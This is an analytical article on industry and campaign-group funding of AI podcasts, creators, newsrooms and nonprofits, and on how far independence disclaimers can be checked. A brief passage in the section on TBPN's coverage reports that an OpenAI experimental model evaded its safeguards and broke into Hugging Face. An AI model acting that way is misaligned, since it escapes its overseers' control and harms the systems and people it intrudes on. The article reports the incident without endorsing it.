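# Industry funding of public discussion about AI, and whether independence disclaimers can be believed

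## What does an independence disclaimer claim?

AI developers, and the cloud companies whose data centres AI runs in, pay for a good deal of the public discussion about AI. Their money reaches podcasts, online creators, newsrooms, nonprofits, open source foundations, university departments and AI safety researchers. Philanthropists and campaign groups that warn about AI pay for some of the same things. Recipients of either sort of money often publish an independence disclaimer, a statement that a funder does not control or influence what they say.

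In August 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a long-form interview podcast, published an interview with Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit, a company that hopes to reverse ageing. In a note accompanying the episode, reproduced on the podcast directory page *Explore every episode of the podcast Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel wrote that he was an angel investor in NewLimit, meaning he had put his own money into the company at an early stage. He added that the investment "did not impact" his choice of Kimmel as a guest or the questions he asked him.

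Patel had invested in NewLimit, not been paid by it, but the investment raises the same worry as a sponsorship because he gains if listeners come to think well of the company. His advertisers, which included Google in that episode, are a separate tie that the note does not cover. NewLimit's share register would confirm the investment, but not that he would have asked Kimmel the same questions without it. Patel does not always claim that an investment made no difference. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, in April 2025, he said only that he was an angel investor in Mechanize, his guests' startup. He did the same for the chip company MatX in *Reiner Pope*, in May 2026, and repeated the disclosure aloud at the start of the interview.

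### Four kinds of statement

Patel's notes on Mechanize and MatX are disclosures, which state that a tie exists but make no claim about its effect. A disclosure is false if the tie does not exist, and misleading if it mentions a small payment but omits a large one. The payer, the recipient, and any auditor or reporter who obtains the accounts can check it. Silence is harder to check, because a reader who sees no disclosure cannot tell whether there is no tie or someone failed to report it. Some ties run through an intermediary. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes an NBC News story about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. NBC told readers that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salary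 of the fellow who wrote the story, and that the institute is one of Tarbell's funders.

Tarbell adds that neither it nor its donors exert editorial control, which is a claim that the funder took no part. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) makes this claim more fully. Tarbell publishes Transformer, which covers AI and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, its funders are not involved in selecting stories and "do not review or influence the content, conclusions, or framing" of its reporting. One email from a funder asking for a story, or one draft sent to a funder for comment, would make most of this false. Editors, reporters and the funder's staff know whether such an email exists, but outsiders usually learn of it only through a leak or a lawsuit. Even the absence of such correspondence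 wouldn't rule out influence, because a funder who never reads a draft may still influence a writer who hopes for another grant.

Patel made that stronger kind of claim about NewLimit when he claimed that the money changed nothing about what he chose to do or say. This is false if he would have picked another guest or asked a harder question had he owned no shares. Nobody can observe what he would have done in that case, including Patel, who can report honestly on his motives and still be wrong about them. Researchers can look for a funding effect, a measured difference between the conclusions of sponsored work and those of comparable unsponsored work. But if 60 of 100 sponsored reviews praise a product and only 40 of 100 unsponsored ones do, researchers still can't tell which reviews the sponsorship changed. It may have changed none, because the sponsor may have hired reviewers who already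 liked the product.

A binding rule takes away a power to interfere, whether or not anyone would have used it. The power that matters most is usually an approval right, which is a funder's contractual power to review, change, delay or block what the recipient publishes. In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit outside evaluator that tests AI companies' models and safety claims, published its assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR explained that by informal understanding they were checking for confidential material, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of their review. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. So METR could truthfully report that OpenAI had changed nothing of substance, even though the contract would have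 allowed it to.

The agreements behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) removed part of that power. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models without getting the right to approve the public report, although each still controlled the release of its own non-public information. A claim to have such a rule is false if the contract doesn't contain the rule or if someone breaks it. The parties and their lawyers can check the contract, a court can enforce it, and readers can check the clause if the recipient prints it.

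When OpenAI (2026) bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, it announced that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and that the purchase agreement protected this independence. OpenAI did not state in the announcement who could enforce the protection or what would happen if it were breached. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane in OpenAI's Strategy organisation, and Fidji Simo, the executive who wrote the announcement, said she looked forward to using the team's communications and marketing ideas outside the show. These arrangements are hard to reconcile with a firewall, which is a rule or division of staff that keeps people who deal with funders away from those who decide content.

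Publishers also make commitments that no outside party enforces. In *Our advertising principles*, the newsletter Understanding AI promises to label every advertisement and to refuse sponsors it is likely to write about, such as Anthropic, Waymo and Nvidia. A reader who saw an Nvidia advertisement there would know the newsletter had broken this promise, but only an insider could check its promise that sponsors never read stories before publication.

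### How money can matter

Most people picture a funder exerting influence through direct orders, telling the recipient what to say or cut. An approval right gives the funder a veto, which can affect the writing even if it is never used, because a writer who knows that a legal team will read the draft may soften it first. Direct orders and approval rights both tend to leave written records.

Funders also choose topics. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and two colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "industrial distraction" and gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funds research on how a sedentary life contributes to obesity. The findings may be correct and even important, but they still draw attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in technology companies' support for research on how users behave rather than on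 how the companies design their products.

People who study or discuss an industry can also depend on it for access. Scientists who study social media rely on the platforms for data, experiments and even basic facts about how the products work, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). Podcast hosts also rely on executives agreeing to be guests. Companies can also make gifts in kind, such as computing credits, model access or data. A recipient who truthfully reports taking no money may still have received substantial support of this kind.

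Most grants and sponsorships end, and recipients who want another may censor themselves, leaving something unsaid because a funder or employer might object, even though nobody told them to. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) warns of a "chilling effect" from companies' power over academic careers, since a company's grant brings a researcher prestige as well as money. METR has described something close to this in its own work, although it depends on the companies for access, not pay. It wrote that the need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it let any company leave the exercise silently before approving the release of that company's private information. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions,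 and a careful editor might have cut those claims anyway, because self-censorship is hard to tell from ordinary caution, even for the person doing it.

People can also be biased without noticing it. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) draws on psychological research which finds that even small favours make people feel a pull to return them, including people of full integrity. An honest denial of bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

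The last route for influence is the funder's choice of recipients, which can work even if none of them is biased. The table below shows which routes remain open even if each statement is true and complete.

| Route | Disclosure | "The funder took no part" | "The money changed nothing I thought or said" | Right to publish without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Open | Closed | Closed | Funder can ask but cannot block |
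| Approval rights | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Choice of topics | Open | Open, unless the claim covers choice of subject | Open, unless the claim covers choice of subject | Open |
| Access to people and data | Open | Open | Open, since access is not money | Open |
| Dependence on renewal | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Self-censorship | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Unnoticed bias | Open | Open | Closed, but the speaker cannot know | Open |
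| Choice of recipients | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The claim that funding had no effect on the work would rule out the most ways a funder could influence it if it were true, but nobody can verify it. A right to publish rules out few of them, though a lawyer can confirm that right in an afternoon by reading the contract.

### When every disclaimer is true

Funders can shift what the public hears through a selection effect, by choosing people who already agree with them, even if nobody changes their view. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a scientific community "without corrupting any particular individual". This can happen whenever scientists differ in their methods and the system rewards merit. Some methods produce results that suit the industry, the industry pays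 the people who use them, and those people publish more and advance. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) likewise urges anyone who wants to limit industry influence to attend to such subtle routes, whereas earlier philosophical work had mostly dealt with explicit, direct ones.

A small invented case shows the size that the effect can reach. Five shows have 100,000 listeners each. On a scale of favourability to a certain company they score −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, so the average listener hears a score of 0. The company sponsors the two most favourable shows, which spend the money on promotion and double their audiences to 200,000 each. There are now 700,000 listeners, and the weighted average is

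(−2 − 1 + 0 + 2×1 + 2×2) / 7 = 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

No host has changed what they say. Both sponsored hosts could disclose the payment, truthfully say that the company took no part and that the money changed nothing they said, and produce a genuine contract that lets them publish without approval. The two critical shows still have their 200,000 listeners, but their share of the audience has dropped from 40% to 29%.

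The example assumes that the new listeners did not already listen to any of the shows. If they instead come in equal numbers from the other three shows, the average rises to 1.0. A group that warns about the company could do the same by funding the two most critical shows, which would move the original average to −0.43.

Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding can make this problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. A plausible reason is that a neutral funder who rewards success will reward the people industry has already made successful. Suppose a foundation with no view of the company now supports the two largest shows, and their audiences double again. The average rises to 9/11, or about 0.82.

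Sponsorship changes the average view only if it makes the shows bigger or keeps shows running that would have closed, not if it just replaces income they would have had anyway. A more favourable average also need not be less accurate, because the favourable hosts may be right. Funding can also buy better work. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites research in which industry-funded academics published more than their colleagues and could take up more novel topics. To detect selection, an investigator would have to compare the people the funder supported with those it passed over, and usually only the funder knows who it passed over.

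### When there is little to lose

Money can also matter very little. Suppose a newsletter earns 95% of its income from subscribers and the rest from ten sponsors who pay equal amounts. If it attacks one sponsor and that sponsor leaves, it loses half a percent of its income, and the attack may bring in more than that in new subscriptions. A newsletter that gets 60% of its income from one sponsor has much more to lose by attacking it. If both print the same disclaimer, a reader has better reason to believe the first, even without knowing anything about its editor's character. The number of funders is only a rough guide, however, because ten sponsors who would all take offence at the same article are more like a single sponsor.

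METR is close to the favourable case on funding. Its donors include The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use what it calls "significant free tokens", which the companies give it (tokens are the units of text they use to measure usage of their models). If a report offended one foundation, METR could look for another, but no donor could replace its access to unreleased models if a company stopped sharing them.

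## How do AI companies pay for podcasts, online creators and newsrooms?

An AI company can advertise on a show or buy it. An advertiser gets a minute or two of airtime and its involvement ends with the campaign, whereas an owner pays the host's salary. Product deals with online creators, grants to newsrooms and licences to use publishers' archives fall between the two. Recipients give much the same assurance of independence, even though their ties to the company are very different.

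### Advertising on AI podcasts

Google advertised in Dwarkesh Patel's August 2025 interview with Jacob Kimmel. Its Gemini division, which makes its chatbot and AI models, has also sponsored TBPN, as have the financial technology firms Ramp and Plaid and the New York Stock Exchange (The Next Web, 2026). Patel and the TBPN hosts talk about AI companies for a living, so Google was paying people who judge its products and its competitors.

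Oracle, which rents out computing power from its data centres, has sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, another interview podcast about AI. The show notes for *The Decade of May 15-22, 2025*, an episode with Logan Kilpatrick of Google, promote Oracle's business software as "AI-powered" and offer listeners a free ebook. An advert for Oracle's cloud service comes 17 minutes into the conversation. In another episode, *Zooming Out on AI, from the Nick Halaris Show*, Oracle shares a sponsor break with Brave, which sells access to its search engine. Oracle competes with Google for cloud customers, so it had little to gain from gentle questions to Kilpatrick. It does gain if listeners believe that AI will need a great deal of computing power, but a host would offend it only by being sceptical about AI as a whole.

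Advertisers can pay large sums to reach small audiences. TBPN averaged about 70,000 viewers an episode, took roughly $5 million in advertising in 2025 and was on track to pass $30 million in 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures that The Next Web repeated. Over about 250 weekday shows, $30 million comes to $120,000 a show, or around $1.70 per viewer. Advertisers pay that much because the audience runs from start-up founders to wealthy investors and executives, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026).

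Listeners can learn a sponsor's name from the episode notes, but not usually what share of the show's income it provides.

### Paying creators to show off products

AI companies also pay online creators to make advertisements for them. Google and Microsoft have paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to a CNBC report cited in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). A campaign is usually a series of posts or videos in which the creator uses an AI tool for real work, such as debugging a program. For shorter campaigns, many AI companies pay up to $100,000 a post. Some creators also get perks such as early access to tools, travel and invitations to events.

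AJ Eckstein runs Creator Match, an agency that connects creators with brands. He told CNBC that some of the bigger companies "have so much money to spend that they don't care to negotiate". Eckstein has an interest in making demand sound strong, but advertising figures also suggest heavy spending. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on digital advertising in the US in 2025, up 126% from the year before.

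An independence disclaimer would make little sense on a sponsored demonstration, because the company paid for the demonstration. But the sponsorship raises doubts about everything else the creator posts. Suppose a creator is halfway through a $500,000 campaign for Google and finds a serious fault in one of Google's products. The creator could lose the next campaign by reporting it, and if the creator says nothing, followers can't tell whether the creator noticed the fault.

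Some creators refuse AI deals. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, turns down all of them. He told CNBC that he had rejected $20,000 to promote image generators and would have rejected a larger offer too, because he could not support something "going to make it harder for normal people to make a living".

Refusals like his strengthen the selection effect, because they leave the companies paying creators who like AI or at least don't mind it. The money lets those creators make more videos about it. Lepiarz can still criticise AI to his 7 million followers, but at his own expense. All these deals promote products, whereas campaign groups pay creators to post political messages.

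### The Atlantic's chief executive and his podcast

Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, hosts a podcast called *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. Its named sponsor is PwC, a consulting and accounting firm. PwC is not an AI developer, but it advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in how people talk about the technology.

Atlantic Re:think, The Atlantic's studio for sponsored content, makes the podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI* (2024). An early directory listing names the studio and PwC as joint creators. PwC provided guests as well as money, and the podcast's feed shows that PwC executives appeared in two of the six episodes of the first season. In one of them, from December 2024, PwC's chief AI officer in the US talked about how business leaders use AI to get ahead of competitors, which is close to what PwC sells to clients.

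The same season had an episode on deepfakes and voice-cloning scams with Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Later guests have included Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of current AI models, and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. PwC's money may have had other effects, but it hasn't kept AI's critics off the show.

In April 2026 the trailer and first episode of the fourth season carried the line "Produced in collaboration with PwC". A week after that episode, Thompson published an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recorded at OpenAI's offices. The interview's notes do not mention PwC.

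Between June and November 2026, the listing for Atlantic Re:think's *The Most Interesting Thing in AI* gained a longer description. It says that the show "is produced independently of The Atlantic's editorial staff" and that sponsored episodes name their sponsor. Unlike most independence disclaimers, which assure the audience that a funder stayed out of the journalists' work, this one says that the journalists stayed out of the chief executive's show. It does not say what part, if any, sponsors had in choosing guests or questions.

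Four people familiar with the situation told the news site Semafor that the podcast had caused friction between Thompson and Jeffrey Goldberg, the magazine's editor, who answers to the board and not to Thompson (Tani, 2026, *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*). Staff complained that when Thompson booked people such as Altman, he undercut the newsroom's own attempts to get them. They were worried less about PwC's money than about access. Altman has limited time for The Atlantic, and Thompson, who also does business with OpenAI as chief executive, is competing with his own reporters for it.

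Owens (2026), in *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*, called the arrangement "pretty harmless". He noted that Thompson explains the separation at the start of each episode, says he has no influence over the newsroom, and doesn't get advance notice of its biggest stories. The sponsorship revenue also goes back into the company. This helps Thompson answer a charge of profiting personally, but it gives The Atlantic as a whole a financial interest in keeping the podcast's sponsors happy.

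Thompson has bypassed the firewall by making something on the business side that looks like The Atlantic's journalism. Nobody in these accounts accuses him of interfering in the magazine itself. But a listener who hears the magazine's name and a former editor of Wired asking good questions could easily miss the difference, however clearly he explains it.

### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

OpenAI is the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, according to Richard Tofel, who once ran the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) put its cash grants to US newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years. OpenAI gave the money through its own People First AI Fund and two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, and made several large one-off gifts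 on top of that. Google and Microsoft have given far less, and Anthropic had given nothing by October 2026.

Tofel thinks newsrooms should take the money. He argues that if an editor keeps a list of unacceptable donors, readers may doubt that the newsroom can cover those donors fairly, and may assume that it endorses the ones it accepts. At ProPublica, he would have taken a cheque from the Koch family's interests if they had sent one. Most large donations can be traced to a successful corporation, so he sees little sense in refusing all corporate gifts. He also thinks newsrooms should experiment more with AI, and much of this money is meant for such experiments.

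But he wants recipients to be clear about what they are taking. He thinks OpenAI almost certainly sees the grants as marketing and hopes they will speed up the adoption of its products and perhaps weaken any appetite for regulation or taxes. The sums matter a great deal to newsrooms but hardly at all to OpenAI, which by his account spent about as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan as it has given out over several years through Lenfest.

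The money may also stop. Tofel recalls that Facebook was once an important funder of news, but it ended its support and then cut off the flow of news to its users. Google largely withdrew its support too. Tofel believes it did so after deciding that publishers were not grateful enough and too keen on regulation. If he is right about Google, a newsroom can feel pressure without receiving any instruction, because it can see that Google's support shrank after publishers backed laws the company disliked.

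Tofel trusts editors to stay independent and says he has often seen them do so, but he warns that the more a funder gives, "the greater the temptation not to bite the hand offering it". He wants newsrooms that take AI money to spend a comparable amount on reporting about AI companies, and to point out colleagues' compromises. He also asks newsrooms to tell readers when an AI company has paid for a tool or project, and to name the company as well as any intermediary that passed on its money. He himself discloses that the American Journalism Project and Lenfest are occasional consulting clients of his. That tie gives him a reason to go easy on the money they distribute, yet most of his article warns about it.

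He is much less worried about the personal fortunes that AI will create, because there will be many rich people with different motives, and a newsroom that loses one donor can try another. That argument is weaker if most of the new donors made their money from the same two or three companies.

### Licences are sales

OpenAI also pays publishers to license their articles, as well as giving grants. In 2024 The Atlantic agreed to let OpenAI use its archives as training data, the text an AI model learns from. Thompson discussed the deal in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). A licence gives the company something valuable for its money, but a newsroom that gets a grant hasn't sold anything, so a funder that loses interest has less reason to pay again.

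A licensed publisher is in a firmer position than a grant recipient in one respect, because OpenAI would lose articles it wants if it walked away over a hostile story. But a licence creates a conflict of interest that a grant does not. AI companies are arguing in court that they may train models on news articles without paying, and Tofel regards them as newsrooms' adversaries in a fight that could decide whether newsrooms survive. A publisher that signs a licence has agreed a price for the right that other publishers are suing over, and its reporters then have to cover those lawsuits.

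Thompson signed The Atlantic's licensing agreement and, in April 2026, interviewed Altman about the future of publishing, among other things. The interview's written notes name the venue but omit the agreement, which is more useful for listeners to know about than the name of an accounting firm. He could also have disclosed the agreement aloud. That September, he discussed what it "has and hasn't delivered" in the Channels with Peter Kafka episode *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*.

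### The Tarbell fellowships

Money from groups that warn about AI reaches newsrooms too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022, pays early-career reporters to cover AI at news organisations for several months. Four of its fellows have worked at Time, several at The Verge, and others at Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and The Information. Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving.

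In autumn 2025, NBC News published its fellow's story about OpenAI's legal tactics without at first mentioning the institute's tie to Tarbell. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, found that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added the disclosure.

OpenAI had a point, because readers should have been told from the start that an organisation described in the story as a target of OpenAI's lawyers was helping to pay the reporter's salary. Tofel wrote his rule about naming the original funder with OpenAI's own grants in mind, and it covers this case too. But the missing disclosure did not make the story wrong, and a company that finds an error in an article usually asks for a correction.

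Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. He told Tani that the fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy and that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He accused OpenAI of attacking the journalist instead of answering the findings. Coefficient Giving also said it has no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company, who would not speak on the record, said the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows.

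That account is plausible, because editors at NBC or Bloomberg would have a lot to lose by taking orders from a charity. But a firewall only stops Tarbell and its donors from interfering with a story. Tarbell still chooses which young reporters to pay, and it chose AI as their subject. Its mission statement includes a commitment to journalism that holds the people and companies building AI "to account". A newsroom that could not afford an AI reporter now has one, and will publish more stories about AI companies even if every story is fair. Critics of the scheme told Tani that it provides free labour but unfairly influences coverage.

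Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, including stories favourable to AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The stories critical of Anthropic matter because critics of Tarbell often associate its funders with that company. He still thought editors should hesitate before taking in journalists paid by a group with a view on one of the biggest stories in the world. Semafor itself had a Tarbell fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani also asked an expert on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

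OpenAI's grants and Tarbell's fellowships leave similar room for influence. In both cases, donors choose the field, recipients want more funding, and the funders promise not to interfere with the stories. The risk is greater with Tarbell in that it pays the people who write about AI companies, while much of OpenAI's money goes to newsrooms' own use of AI. But OpenAI is a subject of the coverage and gains directly from more favorable stories. The Future of Life Institute sells no product, but alarming stories about AI companies help it get the laws it wants.

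### OpenAI buys TBPN

OpenAI bought the online show TBPN on 2 April 2026. Two start-up founders, Jordi Hays and John Coogan, had launched it in October 2024 as the Technology Brothers Podcast. From March 2025 they streamed for three hours every weekday, banging a giant gong to celebrate funding rounds. They insist that they are not journalists, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. Their guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and, several times, Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman had known Coogan for more than a decade and had invested in his first company, which made the meal replacement Soylent.

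OpenAI did not announce what it paid for TBPN. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) cites the Financial Times for a figure in the "low hundreds of millions". Even $100 million would be 20 times TBPN's 2025 advertising revenue and four times the total Tofel counts in OpenAI's grants to US newsrooms. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*, TBPN's advertising business was to close, so OpenAI would also give up that revenue.

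OpenAI evidently wanted something other than income. Fortune (2026) suggested that it may have wanted a channel for its own marketing, at a time when it had struggled with its public image. It may also have wanted the staff, the article added, because it had had no chief communications officer since Hannah Wong left earlier in the year. OpenAI's announcement supports both readings. In it, Fidji Simo, the executive who championed the deal, wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" and praised the hosts' marketing ideas.

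Now that TBPN is closing its advertising business, Google can no longer threaten to withdraw its sponsorship, and the hosts no longer have to please a bank or a stock exchange. But all of TBPN's money now comes from its owner, OpenAI, whereas before it had several sponsors and could have replaced any of them. A host who fell out with OpenAI could not turn to advertisers to keep the show going.

#### Can the promise hold?

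TBPN's founders have backed Simo's promise of editorial independence and, according to Fortune, they say a clause in the deal secures it. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) quotes Altman as writing, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us". He added that he would probably help by occasionally making a stupid decision.

OpenAI has a selfish reason to keep its promise of editorial independence. Simo called that independence "foundational to their credibility", and credibility is a large part of what OpenAI paid for. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told NPR that an outlet's audience may stop taking it seriously if it comes to look like a company organ. In 2021 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched its own online magazine, Future, which published optimistic writing about technology. Futrelle recounts that it closed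 in less than a year and a half, though the firm still makes podcasts and blog posts under its own name.

TBPN's hosts may not have needed persuading either. Elizabeth Spiers, who co-founded the website Gawker, told NPR that they generally believe most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society. Patrick Redford of Defector was harsher, and judged the show "indistinguishable from marketing" before OpenAI owned it. If so, the selection effect seen with grants applies to this purchase too. OpenAI could keep its promise and still get friendly programmes, because it chose hosts who were already friendly.

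Critics object first to the reporting line to Chris Lehane, a lobbyist who became known for handling scandals for the Clinton administration. The Decoder called the promises contradictory because OpenAI pays the salaries, sets the structure and can replace staff at any time. A clause about guests and programming gives a host little protection if OpenAI can still fire him, and OpenAI hasn't said that the clause restricts dismissals.

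The hosts also help OpenAI with its marketing, which makes their independence harder to believe. A host could spend the morning advising OpenAI on how to explain bad news and the afternoon interviewing people about it. Nobody would have to tell him to go easy on the company, because he would already have helped write its side of the story. Hays described the sale as "Moving from commentary to real impact in how this technology is distributed", which is honest about his motives but would do little to reassure a critic of OpenAI.

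Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology Podcast, predicted that TBPN would lose credibility and that people would hear everything it broadcasts as OpenAI marketing. He competes with TBPN for listeners, so he is not neutral, but O'Mara raises much the same risk. Kantrowitz also doubted that the purchase would change many minds, because most people who watch such shows already love technology.

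#### The coverage since April

The best test so far of TBPN's independence came in July 2026, when OpenAI, which owns the show, disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. State and federal lawmakers called for investigations and legal action. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents* quotes Hays's response on TBPN: "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem." The reviewer, Kyle Paoletta, concluded that the hosts' analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and called this "hardly surprising" given the show's ownership.

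Hays's remark is a mild response to a serious failure by his employer, but he might have said something similar before the sale, or about a break-in by a Google model. Paoletta found that Patel, whose podcast OpenAI does not own, was also more interested in the technical details of the attack than in the legal questions or the public alarm. Patel compared the way the AI agents organised themselves to Philip of Macedon assembling an army. If independent hosts responded to the hack similarly, OpenAI's ownership may explain little of TBPN's tone. If TBPN's analysis suits Anthropic as well as OpenAI, that suggests a bias towards the AI industry rather than towards OpenAI.

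A few quotations can't show whether the purchase changed TBPN's coverage. A fair comparison would sample episodes from before and after April 2026 and count how often the hosts criticised OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It would also cover a similar show that nobody bought, because the news about OpenAI got worse over the summer and any honest host would have become more critical. If the share of criticism fell only for OpenAI, and only at TBPN, that would be good evidence that the purchase mattered.

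The guest list would be quicker to check. Zuckerberg and Nadella, who both run companies that compete with OpenAI, appeared on TBPN when it was independent. If such guests stopped coming, viewers would hear less from OpenAI's rivals, even if Hays and Coogan kept full control over whom they invited.

### Refusing the money or declaring the tie

The newsletter Understanding AI avoids most of these problems by refusing sponsorship from companies it is likely to write about. Patel and TBPN could not have taken Google's money under that rule. If a sponsor unexpectedly becomes newsworthy, the newsletter will disclose the relationship in any story that mentions the company, until a year after the sponsorship ends. A company that builds or runs data centres can't sponsor a story about data centres. Sponsors can, however, support coverage of a broad topic such as education, science or robotics. This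 gives them some influence over what readers hear about, because a sponsored topic may get more articles.

Such a policy costs an AI newsletter money, because it turns away the companies most eager to reach its readers. Other publications have gone further and survived. Owens describes New Zealand's National Business Review, which stopped taking advertising and now has more than 14,000 subscribers who pay NZ$499 a year. It covers business, and its readers can often charge the subscription to an employer, so a general newspaper might not manage the same.

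Some ties to AI companies don't come from payments and can't be refused in this way. Casey Newton writes the technology newsletter Platformer, and his fiancé works at Anthropic. *What was Hard Fork?* (Newton, 2026), which is mostly a farewell to the podcast he made with Kevin Roose at the New York Times, opens with that disclosure and a link to a longer ethics statement. He doesn't say in the opening note whether the relationship affects his work. Readers can take it into account whether they think he is soft on Anthropic or suspect he is hard on it to prove a point.

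Newton's household benefits if Anthropic does well, which is a closer tie than the host of The Cognitive Revolution has to Oracle. Newton could leave Anthropic to other writers, but it is one of the most important companies he covers, and its executives were regular guests on his podcast. He and Roose are now starting another show about AI, with NPR as their partner.

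## Who pays for the nonprofits and campaigns that speak about AI?

Money is harder to trace when it goes through a nonprofit than when it buys an advert. A podcast listener who hears an advert for Gemini knows that Google paid for it. With a nonprofit, a company or one of its executives gives it money, the nonprofit hires a marketing agency, and the agency pays a creator to make a video. The viewer sees the creator and perhaps the nonprofit's name, such as Build American AI or the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, but not the donor's.

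### What US law requires

Most US groups that campaign on AI take one of two legal forms. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, but it must spend the money independently of the candidates and report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, can campaign on issues without disclosing its donors. It can also do some election work, but not as its primary activity. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, people usually take this to mean that election work must make up less than half of its spending.

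AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Dark money groups spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from.

Public records don't help much if voters have no reason to look at them. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advert, from a group called Think Big, told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", while another, in Texas, praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters couldn't guess from the name Think Big that the group had anything to do with AI.

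The rules for paid posts are looser still. The Federal Trade Commission requires creators to disclose commercial sponsorship but exempts political messages, and the Federal Election Commission has never adopted its own disclosure rule. Four states require disclosure, but only in state and local races. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes these gaps.

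TikTok bans paid political posts, which can make disclosure worse. Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California paid the influencer Sander Jennings $22,000. He told the Times that he and the campaign had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments so that TikTok wouldn't remove the post. The disclosure ended up in a hidden section for potentially offensive comments.

### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

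In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children who use chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then put forward rival ballot initiatives.

Three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee on 8 January 2026, according to a blog post by the software company Mysterium VPN that summarises a San Francisco Standard investigation. The next day, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they had merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would require chatbot companies to work out which users are children, give parents more control and submit to independent safety audits. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it.

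OpenAI's support for the measure was public from the start, but emails sent to child safety groups in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" without mentioning OpenAI. Several groups signed an open letter against it, arguing among other things that it would shield AI companies from liability. Common Sense Media met with the measure's opponents that month, and the sponsors put the initiative on hold to negotiate with the legislature. In March the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition asked some of the same groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, according to a copy of the coalition's Wikipedia article. OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, but the coalition's homepage and membership page didn't mention it.

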